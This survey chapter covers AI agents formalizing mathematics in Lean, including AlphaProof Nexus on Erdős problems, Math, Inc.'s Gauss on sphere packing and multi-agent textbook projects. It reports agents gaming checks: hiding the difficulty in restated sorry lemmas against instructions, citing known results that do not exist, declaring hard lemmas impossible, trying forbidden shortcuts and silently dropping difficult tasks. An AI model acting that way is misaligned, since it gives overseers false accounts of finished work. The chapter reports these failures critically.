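Open problems are a harder test, because no model can have memorized the answer. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran its AlphaProof Nexus framework on 353 Erdős problems. These were all the Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean in the public Formal Conjectures repository by early February 2026. For each one, the agent received a file with the theorem, a `sorry` in place of the proof, and markers around the parts it could edit. For yes-or-no questions, the agent also chose the answer, so it could prove or disprove the conjecture.

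The full agent runs an evolutionary search over proof sketches, which may still contain `sorry`. It works as follows:

1. A controller picks a sketch from a shared database, along with two others for inspiration.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro revises the sketch over an episode of up to 90 edits, and sees Lean's reply after each one.
3. During the episode it can send unproved goals to AlphaProof up to five times. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure, and a shared cache stores the goals that it settles.
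4. If the new sketch compiles and leaves the theorem intact, it enters the database.
5. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks sketches in groups of seven by how clear, plausible and novel they are. The rankings feed into Elo ratings, like those of chess players.

The ratings are needed because evolution favours the better of two imperfect candidates, while Lean can only report that both are unfinished. To pick the next sketch, the controller considers the 64 with the highest ratings and computes

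score = q + c √(ΣV) / (v + 1).

Here q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the controller has already picked it, ΣV is the total number of picks among the 64, and c is 0.2. Suppose ΣV is 100. A sketch rated 0.9 that the controller has picked 19 times scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. One rated 0.6 with three picks scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the controller picks it first. This keeps the search from putting all its effort into one promising idea.

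Problem 125 gives an example of the kind of proof that results. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the same for base 4. The question, open since 1996, is whether the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B has positive lower density, meaning that its share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

The answer is no. Some powers of 3 and 4 have a ratio close to 1, so we can choose 3^k ≈ 4^m and call this value M. Any sum below M·N then has the form M·y + c, where y is a sum below N and c is a remainder. The remainder comes from the low digits, which contribute at most about M/2 from A and M/3 from B, plus an error that is small if the two powers are close enough. Each y therefore has about 5M/6 possible remainders. This means the share of numbers up to M·N that are sums is at most about five-sixths of the share up to N,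 and repeating the step pushes it towards zero.

In one episode on this problem, the model guessed that the answer was no and reduced the proof to four goals. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. The model judged the fourth too large and split it into smaller lemmas, including one about nearly equal powers. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved everything. The episode took a little over 20 minutes.

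The full agent solved nine of the 353. These nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two parts each on the list, and two of the nine are variants of their problem's main question. Both parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years, and several papers had been written about them. But after the proofs appeared, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and it proved 44.

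The solved Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each, but that figure excludes the failed searches. Each search stopped only when it found a proof or had used 3,000 episodes. If every search had cost $300, all 353 would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was itself a significant expense.

On the problems it failed to solve, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as a `sorry`. It did this even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result, but no such result existed. The rating model missed these problems and gave these sketches the highest ratings, so only the requirement to remove every `sorry` exposed them.

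### When the statement is wrong

The agent first solved two of the nine problems, 125 and 741(i), in versions that had to be corrected. Their Lean statements used "density" to mean natural density, which exists only if the set's share of the numbers up to N approaches a limit as N grows. For problem 741(i), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of Erdős problems, observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, which always exists. People corrected both statements, and the agent solved them again. After every success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

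The OEIS statements needed more care because Gemini had written them. Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence produced its first few listed terms. This check catches many wrong definitions, but a conjecture can still be misstated when its sequence is defined correctly. So the team also reviewed the solutions by hand, and the 44 are those that passed.

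Even a careful reader can get a statement wrong if the source is ambiguous. The agent settled a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open questions for real-valued functions, but Green then said he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately settle that version. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample, people wrote the claim in Lean, and the agent proved that the counterexample works.

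### The basic agent catches up

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested how much of this machinery the nine solutions had needed. Their basic agent has no database, ratings or AlphaProof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file and Lean checks it. If a `sorry` remains at the end of the episode, the model writes what it has learned as a comment in the file, and the next episode starts from only that file. Several copies run independently in parallel, and all stop when one finds a proof.

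The basic agent solved all nine problems. On most of them it cost roughly half as much as the full agent, but on problems 125 and 138 the full agent was two to five times cheaper and substantially faster. Tsoukalas and colleagues had chosen the full design because simple loops did poorly on competition benchmarks when they were planning the project. They attribute the improvement in simple loops to better models as well as to Lean's feedback.

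The comparison favors the full agent because it covers only problems that agent had already solved. The basic agent could at best tie on the number solved, and nobody knows whether it would have proved some of the other 344. The loop depends on a strong model. With Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems when given 100 attempts per problem and 24 hours. AlphaProof on its own, using tree search, also solved none. The database seems useful mainly for coordinating agents that work in parallel, because a version of the full agent with a single prover did worse than the basic agent.

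The main comparison allowed each run up to 48 hours. A two-day run of the basic agent is a chain of separate episodes, like Seed-Prover 1.5's longest searches. Here, only the contents of a file carry over from one episode to the next, so each episode has to leave the file in a state from which the next can make progress.

### Newer models and larger budgets

An even simpler loop did clearly better in a later test on the same OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, gave models a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget. With a cap of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, while AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44. Both averaged about $10 per success.

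This is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks, because the model changed along with the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adamczewski also didn't review the statements again, so some of the 147 proofs may be of misstated conjectures. Rechecking them with comparator reduced the count to 144, mainly because of a defect in five of the formal statements. A more informative test held the models fixed and used a random subset of 100 conjectures. A more complex harness with subagents, lasting memory and a to-do list did no better than the simple loop, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers.

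The share of conjectures solved rose by around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau by $200 per conjecture. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 44% at that price. If the trend continued, reaching 54% would take about $2,000 per conjecture. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians, and one prolific author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

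### A fixed program in charge

None of these loops needs a model to manage the work. An entry in a 2026 competition took this furthest by leaving every coordination decision to an ordinary program. The competition was part of the *3rd AI for Math Workshop* at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Its second track asked for Lean proofs in theoretical computer science, on subjects such as graph theory and the correctness of algorithms, and used comparator to prevent cheating.

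*Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes an entry in which six subagents do the mathematical work. They split the theorem into lemmas, look for counterexamples, prove each lemma separately, build whatever the library lacks and assemble the pieces. A shell script with fixed stages determines which subagent runs next. It passes diagnostic messages between them byte for byte, so no model can distort an error by paraphrasing it. The pipeline solved 30 of the 34 challenges in the team's own Lean checks, with no human involved in any of these decisions.

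Those 30 were worth 600 of the 1,000 available points, so the four unsolved challenges averaged 100 points each, against 20 for the solved ones. This suggests that the pipeline solved the easier problems and failed on the hardest. The success rate also isn't evidence that the fixed program helped, since the same models might have done as well if they had managed themselves.

Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), whose team came second in the same track, tested this directly in *LeanFlow*. They started from two mathematics papers whose statements their system had already translated into Lean and reviewed. A fixed queue manager then gave the model one unproved statement at a time, recorded failed attempts and moved on only when Lean accepted the proof. In other runs they removed the queue, the specialized Lean tools or both. The accompanying paper, also titled *LeanFlow* (2026), explains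 that without the queue the model chose what to work on, though an outer program still kept it working until it finished or had used 2,000 calls.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, finished both papers with the full system, in 1,043 and 1,278 calls. It finished one of the two with the queue but without the tools, and neither in any version without the queue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished both papers in every version, and the queue and tools mostly reduced the cost. On one paper, the full system used 14.3 million input tokens, while the most expensive version used 89.9 million. There were only two papers, with one result per condition, but the results may explain why extra structure helped Kimi K2.5 in OpenProver and made no difference to the stronger models on the OEIS conjectures. A fixed plan can make up for a model losing track of its work, but it adds less when the model can keep track by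 itself.

Of these experiments, the two LeanFlow projects, with 83 and 114 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems), come closest to the projects that last for days. But LeanFlow froze the statements before the proving began. The Erdős, OEIS and Putnam runs also had fixed targets, and a failed attempt on one problem did not affect the others. In a larger formalization, the agents may also have to write the definitions, and a poor definition may cause trouble only after hundreds of lemmas depend on it. Starting again then means discarding those lemmas. A simple loop is effective on a single theorem in large part because restarting loses little work, so its success there is weak evidence about projects where restarting loses a lot.

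## Gauss and the sphere-packing proofs

The startup Math, Inc. built its agent Gauss for these larger projects. Gauss turns mathematical text into Lean definitions, statements and proofs. Between September 2025 and February 2026 it completed three formalizations, each with less human help during the run than the one before. The company revealed little about how Gauss works. After the first announcement, Jason Rute pointed out on the Lean forum that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had trained its own model or built a harness around existing ones.

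### The strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x is approximately x / log x. Its strong form bounds the error in a refined version of this estimate. In *Gauss*, a talk at MIT, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented the formalization of the strong form as completing a challenge that the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had set in January 2024.

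The work took three weeks. According to the launch announcement, which the forum user skybrian excerpted in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization*, Gauss could work autonomously for hours. On its project page, Math, Inc. reports about 25,000 lines of Lean, with some 1,100 theorems and definitions, and mentions "targeted human scaffolding and review".

Auguste Poiroux, who helped start the company, explained what this meant in a Lean forum thread, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025). People wrote the blueprint, although language models drafted some of its informal proofs. Gauss worked mainly upwards from the lemmas that depend on no others. When it couldn't prove one, it returned an analysis of why. Sometimes it had mistranslated the statement into Lean, sometimes the step was too big, and sometimes the blueprint was wrong. A mathematician then revised the blueprint,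 often by adding intermediate lemmas. One statement about an antiderivative ended up with its own branch of the dependency graph.

People also compared the most important Lean statements with the blueprint by hand. Rute gave a toy example of a misstatement. If an agent writes `1/2 < 1` without specifying the kind of number, Lean assumes natural numbers, for which 1/2 rounds down to 0. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but useless in an argument about fractions. Poiroux confirmed that such errors had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the faulty lemma later and sometimes used it, and people had to step in when a misstated lemma was impossible to prove.

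The blueprint was so detailed that Adam Topaz, a mathematician in the thread, thought most of its lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. Rute counted only about 30 definitions, all basic. Three of the seven main files came from Kontorovich and Tao's project; a few statements were changed, and Gauss repaired the proofs. This weakens the comparison between Gauss's three weeks and the earlier project's 18 months. Rute added that many participants in that project had been learning Lean as they went.

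### Eight dimensions: finishing a human project

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that don't overlap, and its density is the share of space they fill. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing in eight dimensions centers the balls on a regular grid of points called the E8 lattice. They fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Viazovska received a Fields Medal for this work in 2022.

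The proof uses an earlier bound by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function f that is zero or negative at every point at distance 1 or more from the origin. Suppose also that its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, is never negative, and that f is not zero everywhere. Then no packing has a density above

(f(0) / f̂(0)) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2).

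The reason is easiest to see for balls of radius 1/2 centred on the points of a lattice. The Poisson summation formula equates the sum of f over the lattice with the sum of f̂ over a second lattice, called the dual, divided by the volume V of one cell of the original lattice. Every term in the first sum except f(0) is zero or negative, so that sum is at most f(0). No term in the second sum is negative, so that sum divided by V is at least f̂(0)/V. Therefore, 1/V is at most f(0)/f̂(0). Each cell contains one ball's worth of volume, so multiplying both sides by the volume of a ball gives the bound.

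Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this bound equals the density of the E8 packing. The function combines two others, a and b, defined by integrals along paths in the complex plane. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the proof in March 2024. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe what people had written before Gauss took over. They had a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions of a packing, its density, the E8 lattice and the magic function. They had also developed much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions from which Viazovska built a and b. And they had stated the main theorem:

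```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The constant on the left is the highest density that any packing can approach. People had already written this statement and the definitions it uses, so Gauss didn't have to choose how to state the theorem formally.

One of the main gaps was the proof of how the Fourier transform acts on a and b. It requires moving a path of integration that touches the real line, where the functions being integrated are undefined. Mathlib had few tools for this. The team had used rectangular paths in its definitions because Mathlib already supported them, but this step needed a different shape. Gauss proved that these particular paths can be moved without changing the integral.

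Gauss reached a complete proof in five days and expanded the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A later pass to shorten and reorganize the code reduced it to 60,000. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the human team had estimated that the remaining work would take six months with existing tools.

### How well the company's account holds up

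Hariharan and colleagues confirm that the work took five days and produced a complete proof, and they stress that Gauss directly used the human code and blueprint. Without that background, Poiroux's account in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* could mislead readers. He recalled that the company had taken the eight-dimensional proof as a test and that the system had suddenly output the entire formalization. Hariharan and colleagues' paper is not a fully independent check, since Poiroux is one of its seven authors, but the others come from the human project.

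Poiroux gave more detail in another forum thread, *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026). People had asked Gauss to upgrade the project to a newer version of Lean, divide the code into modules and correct a tactic for complex numbers. They had not changed the blueprint or given mathematical hints. Poiroux had merged Gauss's work with the latest human version and took the blame for mistakes in the merge.

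Outsiders can't check the claim about hints, because the company declined to share the history of Gauss's changes. The number of agents is also unknown. When a forum member asked how long the work had taken and how many parts had run in parallel, Poiroux answered only the first question. The whole project took five days, but any one agent may have worked for less time.

Chris Birkbeck, a leader of the human project, asked OpenAI's Codex to list the new definitions. It found 161, mostly simple ones such as the right half of the complex plane. Birkbeck concluded that people had supplied all the key definitions. One definition that Gauss added, a measure called cusp width, was a less general version of something already in Mathlib.

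Before anyone announced the result, the project's maintainers confirmed that Gauss had not altered their definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, according to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*. They also looked briefly for code that might trick Lean. David Renshaw, an engineer at a US mathematics institute, inspected the code by hand and ran lean4checker, a program that passes compiled proofs through the kernel again. These checks establish the theorem, but not how closely Gauss's proof matched the one intended in the blueprint, which Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating because of the volume of code.

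### Twenty-four dimensions: starting from the paper

Within days of her first result, Viazovska and four collaborators used similar methods to show that the densest packing in 24 dimensions comes from another grid, the Leech lattice. The human team had no blueprint for this proof. Math, Inc. reports that Gauss formalized it in two weeks with only the original paper as input, searching the literature on its own when needed. Gauss therefore had to work out how to divide the proof into lemmas that Lean could check.

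Gauss probably had more to work with than "only the paper" suggests. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, notes that the 24-dimensional result builds on the eight-dimensional one, though Gauss received no further input from the team. The company also counted the new proof as an extension of the existing code. People had already defined packings, density and the packing constant for any number of dimensions, so stating the new theorem required little more than a definition of the Leech lattice. The Cohn–Elkies bound also works in every dimension. Even with this earlier work, Gauss did much more than fill marked gaps.

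The new 24-dimensional proof brought the combined code from 70,000 lines to about 200,000. Poiroux told Scientific American that the 24-dimensional part was around 120,000 lines, which roughly matches the increase. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) attributes over 200,000 lines to this part alone, but that figure appears to be the combined total.

Line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics the code contains. The combined code peaked at 500,000 lines, 60% of which turned out to be unnecessary when Math, Inc. had Gauss clean it up. In the eight-dimensional project, Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long and separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2.

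### Three kinds of autonomy

Math, Inc. used words like "autonomous" and "automatic" for all three projects, but the division of labour was different each time.

| | Strong prime number theorem | Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | Sphere packing, 24 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input | Detailed blueprint, revised throughout; some earlier code | Blueprint, theorem statement, key definitions and 20,000 lines of code | The original paper; probably also the 8-dimensional code |
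| Left to Gauss | Lean statements and proofs for small planned steps | Missing proofs, helper lemmas and minor definitions | The plan, the lemmas and their proofs |
| Duration | 3 weeks | 5 days | 2 weeks |
| Size | About 25,000 lines | 80,000 lines in total, later 60,000 | 120,000–130,000 lines |
| Checking | Company staff read the critical statements | Human team checked definitions, axioms and code | Human team reviewed it before the joint announcement |

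In the first project, Gauss could run for hours because people kept supplying steps of a suitable size. In the second, people had done most of that planning before the run began. They helped less during the run but probably did more preparation in total, since the team had worked on the project for almost two years. The 24-dimensional proof is the only one of the three in which Gauss seems to have chosen most of its own intermediate goals over a long period. Outsiders also have less evidence about that run than about the other two.

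The three projects don't show how much of the change came from a better agent. The company substantially improved Gauss between the first and second projects, but the second also started with far more usable Lean code.

### The dispute over the eight-dimensional proof

The human team had welcomed AI from the start of its public phase. It accepted code written with Harmonic's Aristotle, and Hariharan used several commercial models to prove a theorem relating periodic packings to packings in general. When Math, Inc. first met the team in autumn 2025, an earlier version of Gauss had already filled 30 `sorry`s, including a contour integral that had held people up for months. The company submitted some of this work and then stopped communicating. In December, Hariharan and Viazovska publicly invited AI companies to join the project.

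On 29 January 2026, Jesse Han, the company's chief executive, emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee the next day. In the Lean community's account, the maintainers say Han began by asking for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing the eight-dimensional case first, and Han replied that Gauss had already done so.

Avigad, who is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, describes two concerns that followed. The first was that the team, most of whom were early in their careers, might lose credit if a press release presented nearly two years of their work as a success for AI alone. The greater concern was that the company would declare the project finished, since volunteers would have less reason to improve the code once the headline result was out. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the participants wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work.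 Avigad called what had happened a "drive-by proving", a phrase he borrowed from the mathematician Matthew Ballard. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had also planned to use part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis.

Poiroux said that Math, Inc. was too small to improve Gauss and contribute to the project at the same time, so it had concentrated on Gauss, and that the complete proof had surprised the company too. Poiroux accepted that its silence might have looked like deliberate secrecy, said that in the excitement the company hadn't fully considered the consequences, and promised more care in future. The company then waited until the team had checked the code before announcing the result jointly with them, credited the earlier work and promised to help maintain the code. The open invitation in December also makes it harder to argue that the team had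 reserved the proof for itself, although inviting people to join a project is not the same as permitting them to complete it in private.

In March, Avigad described the community as cautiously optimistic about the collaboration. The maintainers praised Gauss's code as good for its scale but below their standards, and asked volunteers to help rework it. Hariharan and colleagues had already noticed that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Gauss repeated the same patterns instead of extracting general lemmas, and created many small definitions without the lemmas that would make them convenient to use. In an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026), Hariharan used sphere packing as an example to distinguish verifying a theorem from "canonising" it.

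The cleanup did not work out. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) reported in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team had found it better to discard the generated code and write the eight-dimensional proof properly, with plenty of help from AI. They accused Math, Inc. of having "tried to hijack" the project and judged that its work had contributed nothing to mathematics beyond demonstrating the technology. This judgment is harsher than Avigad's in March and is part of a wider argument over the value of formal code that nobody reads. They gave no figures for the hours spent on cleaning or rewriting, so the size of the difference is unknown. AI tools had also improved since February, so starting again took less work than it would have when the cleanup began.

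## Hundreds of agents on one textbook

Math, Inc. hasn't disclosed how many agents worked on the sphere-packing proofs or how it kept them from interfering with one another, but several other teams published such details in 2026. Like software developers, agents sharing a project can break or overwrite one another's work. Even a single agent that works for weeks can forget what it did earlier and undo it.

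### One agent and its rule book

*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how a single coding agent formalized much of James Munkres's topology textbook in Megalodon, a little-known proof checker based on set theory. The agent was OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 for most of the work and Claude Code for the rest. It wrote 160,000 lines between 21 November 2025 and 4 January 2026, 130,000 of them in the last two weeks. Those two weeks used about $100 of a monthly subscription, although a usage tracker estimated that the same work would have cost roughly $300 a day at API prices.

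The agent sometimes worked for an hour or two, but it usually stopped much sooner and waited for a new prompt. Urban wrote a script that checked the screen every minute. If nothing had changed, the script resent the same prompt, an instruction to read the file CLAUDE.md and follow it. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks, or once every 10 to 20 minutes on average.

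That file holds the project's rules. The agent must save numbered backups, summarize the changes in each one, keep a status line for each of the book's 39 sections, and run a program that lists which theorems still depend on unproved ones. Some rules were added after accidents. The agent once reverted to an old backup and lost 9,000 lines, more than a day's work, so it must now count the lines after each backup and write an explanation if the number has dropped.

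Rules can also lead an agent to a poor approach. The Tietze extension theorem extends a continuous function from a closed part of a space to the whole space, and its proof adds up infinitely many corrections. The book proves the theorem in section 35 but doesn't cover the convergence facts it needs until section 43. The agent tried to follow the book's order, so it wrote out the corrections one at a time instead of proving a general statement about the infinite sum. Eleven corrections took almost four hours and expanded the proof from 865 lines to 5,408. The agent then moved the convergence material earlier, and the finished proof was 10,369 lines long.

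In the last two weeks, Urban intervened mainly by revising the rules, which reached their 14th version, and by twice ordering the agent to finish a particular theorem. The first order didn't mention the rules, and the agent started trying forbidden shortcuts. A sequel, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), covers all 39 sections in another proof assistant with no gaps. It took 24 active days, and about 83% of the interaction with the agent was automated. People mostly stepped in to correct the agent's habits, such as choosing easy goals.

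### Version control for agents

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how a team at Meta put hundreds of agents to work formalizing a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages, Darij Grinberg's introduction to algebraic combinatorics. The team chose this book because Mathlib had the prerequisites but little of the content, and because the book proves most of what it states.

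They ran the project like a software company, using the version control program Git. There is one shared version of the code, the main branch, which must always compile. Each agent works on its own copy, makes a small change and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main branch. Agents don't choose their jobs. A program assigns them according to role:

| Role | Job | Runs |
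|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | State a chapter's definitions and theorems in Lean, with `sorry` for the proofs | 85 |
| Prover | Fill in missing proofs in one file | 8,704 |
| Maintainer | Make progress on one open issue, in any number of files | 6,467 |
| Mathematical reviewer | Compare statements with the book | 6,797 |
| Engineering reviewer | Check naming, documentation and design | 6,805 |
| Triage, scan and progress agents | Close solved issues, look for new ones, track the main theorems | 1,188 |

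An issue is a short text file, kept in the repository, that describes a problem. A prover that finds a wrong statement or a missing lemma can fix the problem or file an issue, which the program later gives to a maintainer. Since issues are ordinary files, changes to them go through the same review as changes to the Lean code.

A pull request can merge only if both reviewers approve it, it doesn't conflict with the main branch, and the whole project still compiles. If one of these conditions fails, the agent gets a description of the problem and can try again, for up to ten rounds. Either reviewer can also reject a pull request outright, for example because it duplicates an existing result.

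After a week, the repository had proofs for all of the team's 340 target definitions and theorems, in 130,000 lines and 5,900 declarations. The 30,000 agent runs, all with Claude Opus 4.5, processed 83 billion input tokens and wrote 561 million. The input total counts text again each time a model reread it. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate the cost at $100,000, or about $200 per page, which they consider similar to the salaries of a human team. Their logs didn't record how much of the input qualified for the discount on reread text. Without that discount, the cost would have been $430,000.

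Most of the work never reached the main branch. Of the about 16,400 runs that were not reviews, 3,490, or roughly one in five, ended with a merged change. Another 6,120 runs stopped when the system failed or restarted, and they used about half of all tokens.

### Definitions without an owner

The reviewers compared each definition with the book, but no agent was responsible for ensuring that the project defined each concept only once. Three chapters separately defined an N-partition, a list of N non-negative whole numbers in non-increasing order. An agent wrote a shared definition to replace all three. Two files switched to it, but the third had 8,000 lines built on its own version, so the agents proved the two definitions equivalent and kept both.

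Wrong definitions did more damage. The Bender–Knuth involution is a map on tables of numbers whose rows never decrease. In the simplest case, a single row of 1s and 2s, it swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s, so 1 1 1 2 becomes 1 2 2 2. Applying it again must change the leftmost two 2s back into 1s. The project had two definitions of this map, each with a different mistake. One changed the rightmost two 2s instead, giving 1 2 1 1, which is not a valid row because it decreases.

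Provers kept proving whatever lemmas happened to hold for the faulty definitions. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples, but none traced the problem to the definition and fixed it. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that their prompts made this worse by emphasizing progress on proofs, while reviewers resisted changes that would break existing code.

The system in *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) might have caught the error earlier. Its agents prove several well-known facts about each new definition before any others build on it, much as programmers write unit tests. The faulty version would have failed a test that it is an involution, a map that undoes itself when applied twice, because it turns 1 1 1 2 into 1 2 2 2 and then into 1 2 1 1.

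Other failures came from how the work was organized. Agents tried to prove theorems that the book only cites, although they had been told not to. For one formula about domino tilings, they started to build a theory that the targets didn't need. The project tested merges one at a time, and by the time a change reached the front of the queue, the main branch had often changed. Agents then gave up and filed issues, which launched more maintainers, whose changes lengthened the queue. When the team required agents to document carefully what was blocking them, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats" and explained why a distant issue prevented any progress.

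People managed these problems during the run. They changed prompts, roles and review rules a handful of times, restarted the system to fix technical faults, and paused it several times so that separate agents could report what was blocking each remaining target. Gloeckle and colleagues call this input negligible and say they deliberately avoided studying the proofs. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a later paper by much of the same team, describes the run as "without human intervention", which is fair only if it refers to the mathematics.

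The later paper's system, AutoformBot, starts a task only when its prerequisites are finished. It also tests merges in batches, and if a batch fails to compile, it splits the batch until it finds the bad change. With one bad change among 16, this takes about five builds instead of 16. The system ran for about a week on each of 26 textbooks and formalized 2,855 of 4,007 targets (71%), but completed none of the books. It used about 64 million tokens per completed target, compared with about 246 million in the first project, although the newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, may account for some of the reduction. *FormaTheoria* (2026) goes beyond textbooks to build one connected theory from many separate publications, working towards the classification of finite simple groups.

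### One file, four kinds of agent

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, restrict agents more tightly. Their system formalizes research papers, which leave out many steps that a textbook would spell out. People supply the paper and the exact statements of the theorems to prove. A single Lean file then serves as the plan, the proof skeleton and the shared record. A simplified entry looks like this:

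```lean
@[blueprint "lem:tail"
  (statement := /-- the claim in ordinary mathematics -/)
  (proof := /-- the argument, citing earlier lemmas -/)]
lemma tail_bound ... : ... := by
  sorry_using [peak_exists, growth_bound]
```

The placeholder `sorry_using` marks a missing proof and names the lemmas that it should use. Four kinds of agent, all running GPT-5.5, have different rights over the file:

- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the first version, with every proof missing.
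- The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with the statements that people supplied. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything.
- A Worker proves one lemma. It can edit the lemma's proof and explanatory text and add helper lemmas directly above it, but it can't change the Lean statement.
- The Refiner repairs defects that the others report. It can change statements, but only within the smallest connected group of lemmas that the defect affects.

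The design addresses four ways long runs go wrong. First, statements drift from the paper, so each Worker starts by checking that its lemma states what the proof needs and looking for easy counterexamples. Second, dependencies become tangled, so an automatic check rejects any change whose written argument cites different lemmas from those Lean finds in the proof. It also rejects lemmas that nothing later uses, since these suggest that an agent has gone off task. Third, agents lose context, so each job is short, and agents communicate only through the file, pull requests and issues. Fourth, repairs can break distant work, so if a new statement invalidates a finished proof, the Refiner must remove the whole proof and a Worker starts it again. This happened 12 times in the largest run.

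Workers take only lemmas whose prerequisites already have proofs. Each Worker edits a separate region of the file, so the changes can merge in any order. None of the 135 merged Worker changes caused a conflict.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two 2026 papers about Erdős problems. One proves that certain sums of rapidly shrinking fractions are irrational, and the other studies sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. In three runs, the system proved all seven target theorems and 258 lemmas and theorems in total.

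| Run | Lean lines | Workers launched | Longest chain of agent work | Cost at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Graham paper, four theorems | 8,513 | 58 | 11.6 hours | $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 3,988 | 33 | 11.5 hours | $189 |
| Problems 164 and 1217, building on 1196 | 14,592 | 111 | 40.7 hours | $624 |

Harmonic's Aristotle, given the same papers and statements, failed on the first after 40 hours and on problem 1196 after 24 hours. A Worker also found a gap in the published Erdős–Graham proof. The proof relies on every term in a certain block exceeding an exponential bound, but its assumptions don't guarantee this for the second-to-last term. The Refiner closed the gap by adjusting a supporting lemma.

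An earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about twelve days on the same paper without proving any of the four theorems. It restarted its plan about eight times and ended with 12,910 lines and 26 remaining `sorry`s. The Refiner had no access to the paper, so when a lemma was stuck, it invented machinery that the paper didn't contain, and each repair took the file further from the source. Workers could also declare a lemma impossible if they expected its proof to exceed a fixed number of lines, and they used this to avoid hard proofs. After Zhang and colleagues changed both rules, a fresh run finished in about three days. They made the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

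The new rules don't catch everything. When the team tried to formalize a recent disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, Mathlib lacked most of the number theory it needed. The Blueprinter represented a number field, a central object in the proof, by a dummy record with placeholder values. This passed every automatic check. The run stalled only when later steps needed properties of a number field that the dummy record lacked.

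### What carries over from one day to the next

The repository provides most of the continuity in these projects. Meta's agents averaged 55 turns each, but their code and issues remained after they finished. Urban's agent instead had one long conversation, which the software periodically condensed. Twice the conversation's file grew too large to continue, and Urban replaced it with a copy from 18 December. That copy predated nearly all of the 130,000 lines, so the agent had to learn about its recent work from the project's files. Two days after the second replacement, the agent finished the Tietze proof. Urban preferred the old copy to an empty conversation, so the agent's early experience may also have helped.

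Long conversations can make an agent perform worse. AutoformBot's orchestrator worked in a single conversation, and over long runs it began to issue vague tasks and silently stopped assigning difficult ones. The team got better results by having fresh agents analyze failures. In a test on a book with 39 targets, the full system completed 77% of them within a fixed budget, compared with 57% without an agent to study failures and write advice for the next attempt.

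In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) relied on written notes in the same way to formalize a theorem from quantum physics. Their agents worked in limited sessions and left about 450 files on failed approaches, false statements and useful techniques. Every new agent had to read up to ten of these files.

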